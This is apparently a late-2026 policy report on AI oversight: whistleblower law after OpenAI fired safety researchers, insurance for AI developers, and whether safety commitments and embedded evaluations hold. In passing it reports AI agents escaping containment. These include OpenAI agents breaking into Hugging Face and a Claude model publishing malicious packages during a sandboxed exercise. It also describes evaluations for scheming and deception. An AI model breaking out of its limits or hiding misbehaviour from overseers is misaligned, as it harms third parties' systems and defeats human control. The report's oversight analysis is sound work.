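It is less clear that they reported a danger SB 53 covers. Balesni worried that companies would build models nobody could monitor. A court might accept this as a warning that a model could escape its developer's control. But he would also need reasonable cause to believe that what he reported created a specific and substantial danger of a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires, and a warning about where the industry is heading may be too general. They could instead show that they reported a breach of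 SB 53 itself, but none of the three has publicly said that they reported one.

The biggest obstacle is who received the information. METR is not a government authority, and nobody there had authority over Korbak. Even if he proved that OpenAI fired him for the way he talked to METR, that alone would not establish a breach of SB 53's whistleblower rules. The same is true of Balesni's contacts at rival companies. His discussions with OpenAI's leaders are more promising, because some of them probably had authority over him. He would have to show that he told them about a danger the law covers, and that this contributed to his dismissal.

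Wang's dispute over the email doesn't involve a disclosure. To use SB 53, she would have to identify a separate report that the law protects and argue that OpenAI used the email as a pretext.

If any of the fired employees got that far, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. It may well be able to, since it says its investigation found clear violations, but a court would expect to see the evidence. The employees might also have claims outside SB 53. Luskin notes that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds.

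### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff share. A detailed account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face could help someone repeat the attack, and rivals would pay a great deal for information about an unreleased model. Careless sharing could also damage outside evaluation, because a developer that doesn't trust its staff to respect agreed limits will probably give evaluators less access. Even the right-to-warn signatories, who wanted more freedom than any of these laws provides, accepted that staff should protect trade secrets.

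Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch nevertheless argue that without outside enforcement, companies will disclose only what they want to. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and didn't disclose the German wiki edits until outsiders found them. OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord, which promised outside audits.

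The paper argues that this exposes a contradiction, because OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That is a little unfair, since a company can consistently open its files to an evaluator it has appointed and forbid staff to send documents without approval. The paper's general argument is stronger. An auditor sees what the company provides and what the auditor thinks to request, while employees may know what is missing. An auditor who can't hear from them freely could approve a safety plan that staff know the company isn't following. None of the accord's four commitments protects an employee who tells an auditor that something is missing.

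Clear written rules would remove much of the conflict. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Any developer could do this in a few pages, listing what staff may share, with whom, and who has to approve it. A legislature could also add approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected disclosure, if those evaluators are also bound to secrecy. The developer would keep its trade secrets, and an employee in Korbak's position would know in advance whether a conversation was safe.

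### Do staff use the channels, and do they trust them?

Limited evidence suggests that many employees don't trust the official channels. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former insiders for its *Call on AI Companies* to publish their whistleblowing policies. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using official channels. Punishment that subtle would be very hard to prove under any of these laws. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employer less than their colleagues do, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are.

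When the initiative campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The initiative did not name the company.

LawAI warns that a company could often work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if only a small group may use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid it to try. An employee may report a good-faith belief through the internal channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the procedure correctly, be identified and have no claim under this part of SB 53. Companies also need some way to send anonymous reporters the monthly updates. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI's published policy zero for anonymous two-way contact, though the company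 may have a separate procedure that meets the requirement.

A review by the initiative (AIWI) of six cases involving publicly named whistleblowers is more encouraging. All six had tried internal channels before they went outside, and some change at the company followed every time. Shane Jones, for example, warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft never withdrew the product, but it updated some safety features. These six cases are a poor guide to the typical result, because such a review would miss people who gave up after their complaints went nowhere and people whose companies fixed the problem quietly.

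The risk also differs between companies. When Coxon attacked Anthropic in September, several of his former colleagues publicly supported parts of his account, and none is known to have lost a job over it. The three researchers dismissed from OpenAI say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang told the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI rejects that explanation of the firings, but even staff who doubt Wang may become more careful about what they say to an evaluator.

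Better figures should start to appear in 2027. From 1 January, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary, without names, of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. A low number could mean that companies are dealing with problems internally, or that staff are afraid to report them. To tell the difference, the public would also need to know how many people use the companies' own channels and what happens to those people afterwards. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish either.

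## Will insurers cover frontier developers, and do developers need them?

An insurer that asks a developer for a safety plan might lose a customer, a much smaller risk than an outspoken employee takes. But insurers spent much of 2026 looking for ways to avoid covering losses from AI, and the largest developers are rich enough to go without most insurance.

### The new exclusions

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before generative AI became common. The policies neither include nor exclude it, so an insurer would usually have to pay for an AI-related loss as it would for any other. The industry calls this "silent AI" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions that insurers can choose to add to their policies. ISO's wording can spread quickly because about 82 per cent of American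 property and casualty policies use its forms, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

The three exclusions apply to liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or wrongs them in another way, such as by defaming them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes descriptions of each exclusion from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

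| Exclusion | Cover it changes | Harm it removes if generative AI is the source |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could remove cover for a shop whose chatbot falsely called a customer a thief. CG 35 08 would matter more to a manufacturer that used generative AI to design a product that then hurt someone.

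Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80 per cent of these requests, according to The Information, as summarized by PYMNTS. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had also applied. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

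Berkley has gone further than ISO with an "absolute" exclusion for three other kinds of insurance, including the kind that protects a company's directors. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, or over the customer's AI policies and procedures. An insurer with that exclusion loses nothing if those procedures are bad, so it has no financial reason to read a safety plan.

Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. In June, *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (Insurance Insider, 2026) reported that its sources did not often see American insurers using the exclusions. Insurers were competing hard for customers, and a policy with a large gap in coverage is difficult to sell. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. By November, the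 exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Ryan Griffin, who arranges cyber insurance for companies, thought in July that the alarm was overdone. He wrote in *Worried About AI Risk?* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) that existing policies already covered most AI losses and that only some general liability insurers were adding exclusions. Berkley's wording is a clear exception, but Griffin may well have been right about the typical policy that summer. There is no known public count of policies that contain an exclusion.

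### Who loses cover

Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". An insurer could apply that to an accountant who used a chatbot to edit a letter. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a note for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, warns retailers, manufacturers and banks that they can lose cover because of AI tools they bought.

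The exclusions affect frontier developers differently. A general liability policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion attached would be nearly useless to OpenAI, since generative AI is its whole business. But a company that size negotiates its AI cover separately through a broker, so a change to a standard form doesn't determine what it can buy.

Early court rulings have also mostly gone against businesses and people who use AI. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, and an American court punished a lawyer who cited cases that an AI had invented. OpenAI, by contrast, won a defamation case over a false accusation by ChatGPT. Insurance Insider infers that the exposure will spread across ordinary corporate policies, but a handful of rulings is a small sample. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports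 that a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits found hardly any involving businesses that use AI yet. The big copyright suits are usually against developers.

The exclusions could still put indirect pressure on developers. A business that loses its cover might ask its AI supplier for evidence that the model is safe, and a published safety plan would be part of that evidence. But the business might prefer a promise that the supplier will pay for any losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some unlimited promises of this kind. A customer with such a promise has less reason to ask how the developer controls its models.

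### What cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

The best public figure for a developer's own cover is more than a year old and disputed. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, with help from the broker Aon, had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Dey's (2025) summary for Reuters adds that another source put the figure much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it faced. No comparable figure is known for Anthropic.

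Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the newspaper that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that supply models. Less than three months earlier, in testimony that CSIS quotes, he had told a Senate subcommittee that insurance "imposes performance standards" and changes how companies behave. Both statements may be true, but an insurer can't impose standards on a company it can't cover.

In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who said the company had used their books without permission. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was using some of its own money for potential settlements. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that insurance had not paid the full amount.

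| Amount | Size | Compared with the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies, 2026 | $50 million | 3% |
| OpenAI's reported cover, 2025 | Up to $300 million, disputed | 20% at most |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| Anthropic's money on hand, October 2026 | $131 billion | 87 times as large |

The position had not visibly improved by late 2026. Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*,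 2026). The head of cyber insurance at the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, 2026).

No insurer is known to have asked for that warning. Securities law is a much better explanation, because companies that sell shares to the American public have to tell investors about serious risks.

### Do developers need insurance?

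Anthropic could pay for most losses itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement is about 1.1 per cent of what remains, and equals about eight days of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Anthropic has also promised to spend several times its cash on computing, but a $300 million policy would still make little difference to its finances.

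OpenAI was in a similar position a year earlier. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared OpenAI's possible $300 million of cover with the $60 billion it had raised from investors. The cover would equal 0.5 per cent of that sum. The company considered setting aside some of the investment for claims and discussed forming a captive insurer. It is not publicly known to have done so.

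According to EconoFact, the largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much insurance as they would like, and self-insurance is a response to that shortage. Insurers are offering enough to cover losses that a rich developer could pay for itself, but not losses that could ruin it. A smaller developer might value a $50 million policy far more.

Self-insurance also removes the outsider who might ask for a safety plan. Fenwick recommends that companies that can't buy AI cover set up a captive (an insurer they own), because it can pay for losses that commercial policies exclude. But the captive's underwriters would work for the developer and are unlikely to withhold cover until it publishes a plan. An outside insurer would scrutinize the developer only if the captive bought reinsurance.

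Developers probably need insurers most for directors' and officers' insurance. It pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders for misleading them or failing to oversee the business, so it protects the leaders' own savings as well as the company. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that the cost of this insurance is rising. A company with public shareholders can also expect more of these suits, and an insurer that might have to pay for them has good reason to ask what the company has promised about safety and whether it has kept those promises.

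This is probably the best place for an insurer to ask for a safety plan. But a cautious insurer might want the company to have a detailed plan and say little about it in public, because shareholders could quote any promise the company later broke.

Developers may also need insurance to satisfy their customers. CSIS calls it "utterly routine" for businesses to refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant cover. If a developer's largest customers required it to hold a large policy from an independent insurer, that insurer would gain much of the influence it now lacks.

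### After the 2026 break-ins

The insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies after AI agents broke into real companies in the summer of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The article is a Reuters report that draws on interviews with analysts and eight executives.

Cyber policies are usually written for losses that start with a security event, such as a criminal breaking in. It is unclear whether they would pay if a company gave an AI agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent instead exploited one, moved through the company's systems and exposed private data. There would be no conventional hacker, and the agent's initial access may have been authorized.

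Insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident, and treated AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions, especially for a failure in one model that harms many organizations at once. The ISO exclusions may not help much here. A senior British underwriter told Insurance Insider that they deal with chatbots and generative AI but do not effectively cover agents.

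In *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, the insurance journalist Martin Hinton (2026) took up a question Erin Kenneally had raised a year earlier, whether a company's policy would pay if customers sued because its AI agents had broken into systems or spread malicious code. Anthropic had just described such an incident. During a security exercise that should have had no internet access, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes that security companies ran all 15 as isolated test machines, so probably no one had a loss to claim for.

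Without a large claim, insurers had little reason to act quickly. Recamara (2026), in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*, cites an industry report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still falls under policies never designed for autonomous systems. No insurer is known to have responded to the break-ins by asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google to publish anything. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing and promised access to outside evaluators, but staff, rivals and the incidents themselves explain those steps much better than insurers do.

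### Specialist AI policies

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover models that perform worse than promised, give false answers or infringe intellectual property, according to Claims Journal. Testudo also writes standalone AI policies, and AIUC insures AI agents and has them audited against its AIUC-1 standard. PYMNTS reports coverage limits in this market of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars.

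These insurers do look at how their customers manage AI. Before Munich Re insured the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, it evaluated the tool. Beazley, a more general insurer, now asks customers a structured set of questions about how they govern their AI and makes cover conditional on the answers. CSIS presents both as early signs of insurers setting standards instead of withdrawing.

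None of these insurers is publicly known to ask for a model developer's frontier safety framework or safety plan. Some may ask, since underwriting questionnaires are often private, but they have little commercial reason to. The quality of a mortgage tool's decisions, for example, depends on its data and testing, and hardly at all on what the maker of the underlying model would do about superintelligence.

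CSIS complains that insurers can't see which models their customers use. An insurer that started asking could easily also ask whether the model's developer has published a safety plan, and charge slightly more if it hasn't. OpenAI would ignore one customer's higher premium, but it might take notice if thousands of businesses paid more for insurance because they used its models.

The specialists are still too small for that. Bill Pieroni of DXC, which supplies software to insurers, expects standalone AI insurance to bring in $1 billion of premiums by 2029. Cyber insurance already brings in about $15 billion.

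### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and both sides of the argument cite it. Schwarcz and Wolff, who also doubt that insurers can judge AI developers, find its record discouraging. One reason to agree with them, according to CSIS, is that the market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to check what customers told them about their security. Insurers could price the risk but did much less to reduce it.

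The same CSIS paper also credits cyber insurers with influencing corporate security. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades but passed only narrow laws, and in the meantime companies' practices depended on what underwriters required. In the 2010s, the underwriters' questionnaires became the standard security checklist.

These claims are compatible, because insurers may have persuaded thousands of companies to adopt the same basic precautions without finding out how well each company used them. But neither claim establishes whether insured companies suffered fewer or smaller attacks, which is the most important question for anyone citing the precedent.

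Defenders reply that insurers became stricter with experience. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, they increasingly refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treats such conditions as established practice and argues that insurers should require good AI risk management before offering full cover.

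The reply is persuasive about simple precautions. An insurer can check in minutes whether a company uses a second login step, and has seen many claims from companies without one. Nobody has comparable evidence about which parts of a safety plan would prevent a disaster. Cyber insurers also got these improvements privately, because they wanted their customers to have better security and didn't need them to publish a description of it.

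### The verdict on insurers

No public evidence links any frontier developer's safety plan, frontier safety framework, system card or whistleblowing policy to an insurer. The attribution tests can't be applied, because no insurer is known to have demanded that a developer publish such a document. Whether insurers can get developers to publish is therefore untested. The exclusions don't count as a test, because if an insurer refuses to cover AI at any price, a developer can't regain cover by publishing something.

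Insurers may have had some influence in private. Whoever sold OpenAI its cover in 2025 presumably asked how it managed the risks, and may have seen documents that the public hasn't. Unless an insurance deal specifically requires publication, the insurer is likely to get the information it needs without the public learning anything.

### What would make insurers matter

Compulsory cover would make the biggest difference, as Iran's oil trade illustrates. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships, so most tankers could no longer deliver the oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS uses the case to show how much power insurance can have, but it had that power because ports required it. A developer can release a model without showing anyone proof of insurance, and will be able to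 until a law or its largest customers require it.

Developers would want more cover if their liability were clearer. The suits that California and eight other states have brought against OpenAI could help settle how far a developer is responsible for what its models do. If a court ruled that a developer must pay when its agents break into someone else's systems, both the developer and its insurer would have a reason to care about control of those agents. A ruling that put the cost on the business using the model would mean that mostly that business, rather than the developer, sought insurance and faced insurers' questions.

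A large paid claim might change insurers' behaviour faster than either, but at first it could make cover harder to get. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack hit companies including Maersk, Merck and Mondelez, and those without cyber insurance tried to claim on their property policies. Property insurers resisted these claims and began adding cyber exclusions. In 2019 the Lloyd's market told its insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses, and cyber insurance grew into a separate business. Griffin expects the same to happen with AI after "a big, visible AI loss". Developers could then lose their existing cover well before any insurer offers to restore it with conditions.

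The questions insurers ask also depend on the kind of claims they have paid. After paying for a copyright settlement, an insurer will want to know where a developer got its training data. The insurer would ask how the developer detects a misbehaving model and when it would stop development only after a costly loss of control.

Congress could act before such a loss occurs. CSIS recommends that it prepare a federal backstop, modeled on the one for nuclear accidents, for AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. It also recommends that governments license independent organizations to check how companies manage AI risk. A developer that expects taxpayers to cover its worst losses would find it hard to refuse conditions, which could include publishing a safety plan. If Congress provides the backstop without that condition, developers will have even less reason to publish a plan to satisfy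 an insurer.

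## Do published commitments hold?

A published safety plan would help only if the developer followed it. No full plan exists to test, but AI companies have made many smaller public promises, and their record of keeping them is mixed.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, the same day Anthropic made a similar promise. Just over nine weeks later, OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" to work inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

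| Assessor | What it examines | Size and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Chooses its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, agreed in outline |
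| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training runs, and documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything else, and it approves each person Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, which helps keep Transluce independent.

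Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI reads it first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Apollo accepted a similar arrangement. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups are allowed to tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal within OpenAI's governance but not outside it. The appeal goes to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

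The worst term is a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught that attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Transluce finds a similar problem in an internal model this winter, it can tell the board committee, which receives the unredacted report, but it cannot tell the public.

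The rules also tightly restrict contact with staff. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. An engineer who wanted to tell an assessor quietly that a test was missing would have no approved way to do it. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders.

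### How far the pilot falls short

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that traced OpenAI's agents across the web, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read staff Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly back away from. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

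OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking current safety claims.

Some of that is fair, since no company would let outside assessors read everything in their first week, and a first phase can be small. The pilot also goes further than earlier reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and decided which non-public facts METR could publish. The pilot adds on-site work, training records and at least some conversations with the people who did the training.

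With its small first phase, OpenAI has so far delivered part of Altman's pledge to provide access like an employee's. An employee would not normally be limited to speaking with approved colleagues. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details, and that round will be a better test of whether Altman meant what he wrote. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

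The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an audit.

### How the frameworks changed

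Altman's pledge was a post on X. Frontier safety frameworks are longer and more formal, and companies have weakened those too.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document". Under that version, the company could release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In a February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) still said it checked that its safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable levels prior to any model release". Two months later, OpenAI added an exception in the framework's second version: "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

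OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unguarded system would raise the danger for everyone and leave OpenAI's own safeguards with less to prevent. It also set conditions: it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI is not known to have used the exception. The reasoning makes sense for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer in the industry lower OpenAI's standard.

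In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks under the framework. In May 2026 it included a related risk, harmful manipulation, in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published to meet its legal duties. It probably did so because the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess.

Anthropic made the bigger retreat. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. It lists many of the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry rather than steps Anthropic will take alone. According to TIME, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that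 it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises binding one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act, that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company might be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It promised instead to publish regular reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals, and to have some of the reports reviewed externally. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without a clear threshold for action, the danger could grow gradually without ever prompting a response.

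Anthropic's new text is probably more honest than the old one, since the company may never have been willing to stop while its rivals continued. But the text is an imperfect guide to what the company does. In early December, ten months after it dropped its promise to pause, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was delaying its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. Anthropic had also created a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. The delay to the run may last only a few weeks, but no published framework is known to have required it.

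### Scoring companies against their own promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to measure whether companies keep such commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023, into a detailed scoring rubric and graded 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent.

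The wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* breaks the scores down. The seven companies that signed first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged about 45 per cent. Companies did best on sharing safety research, at 71 per cent, and scored 62 per cent on red teaming. They did worst on protecting their model weights, at 17 per cent, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

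The researchers could grade only what companies made public, and companies have good reasons to say little about their defences, so a company that scored zero on security may still have protected its models. The study therefore measures how well outsiders can check a promise at least as much as whether the company kept it. That is still useful to know, because a company can more easily break a promise that nobody can check.

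OpenAI's promise about computing power was hard to check even though it contained a number. In 2023 the company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had co-led that work, later said OpenAI had not kept the commitment. Altman then reaffirmed it in 2024, but as at least 20 per cent for safety in general (The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). Many kinds of work could count as safety in general, and OpenAI named no outside party to measure the share.

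### The Midas Project's complaint

Since January 2026, SB 53 has legally required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the Midas Project has tried to use this requirement against OpenAI.

Its first attempt, in February, concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high", that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model going rogue, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

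The September complaint depends less on interpretation. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations and objects most to the missing assessments for loss of control, a risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated on other people's computers.

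OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments don't address the main complaint. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case a court would have to decide whether it also had to publish them.

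As far as is publicly known, no one has asked a court to enforce these commitments. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog can only complain. In September the Attorney General's Office said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, but by early December it had not announced a finding on the tiers. The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

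California sued OpenAI in November under older laws. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

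### Is weak text worth having?

Sceptics can argue from these cases that more pressure to publish will mostly produce longer and vaguer documents. A precise commitment gives critics something to measure, so a company that publishes one may end up in worse trouble than a company that publishes nothing. OpenAI would face no complaint about missing tiers if it had never created them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Companies therefore have a reason to choose easy ones. Anthropic got bad headlines for admitting that it wouldn't pause alone, while DeepSeek, which is not known to have promised a pause, had nothing to retract.

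Defenders of publication think other people can use even a weakly worded plan. According to AIWI, Anthropic has published a procedure that staff can use to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An insurer could refuse a claim from a developer that ignored its own framework, and a customer could write the framework into a contract. Published statements may be most useful in court. California's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on OpenAI's reassuring public statements.

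So far only watchdogs, journalists and the state have made much use of published commitments. No insurer or customer is known to have enforced one, and the state has not won its case. But the sceptics' lesson doesn't quite follow, because silence would have protected OpenAI from the claim that it misled people, but not from the claim that its testing was a public nuisance, which depends on what its agents did. Reporters could also show that the November pilot fell short of the standard Altman had published in three words about access. Without those words, they would have written up the pilot as a generous gesture.

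Vague commitments deserve much less credit than precise ones. Calling the text "ambiguous" was enough to answer the February complaint, and nothing happened afterwards. Staff, courts and customers can enforce a promise only if they can tell when the company has broken it, so anyone asking for a safety plan should care more about its precision than its length.

### What makes a commitment harder to drop

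OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California, which let it restructure its business, contains both a vague promise and one with a deadline. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office says the state won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", a phrase whose meaning could be disputed for years. The agreement also gave OpenAI's nonprofit one year to appoint a director who does not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to calm the uproar over its agents. That may be right about the timing, but the agreement required an appointment by late October anyway.

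| Commitment | Date or measurable test | Outside checker | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI weapons, 2018 | None | None | No | Deleted in 2025 |
| OpenAI: computing power for safety, 2023 | 20 per cent over four years | None | No | Disputed |
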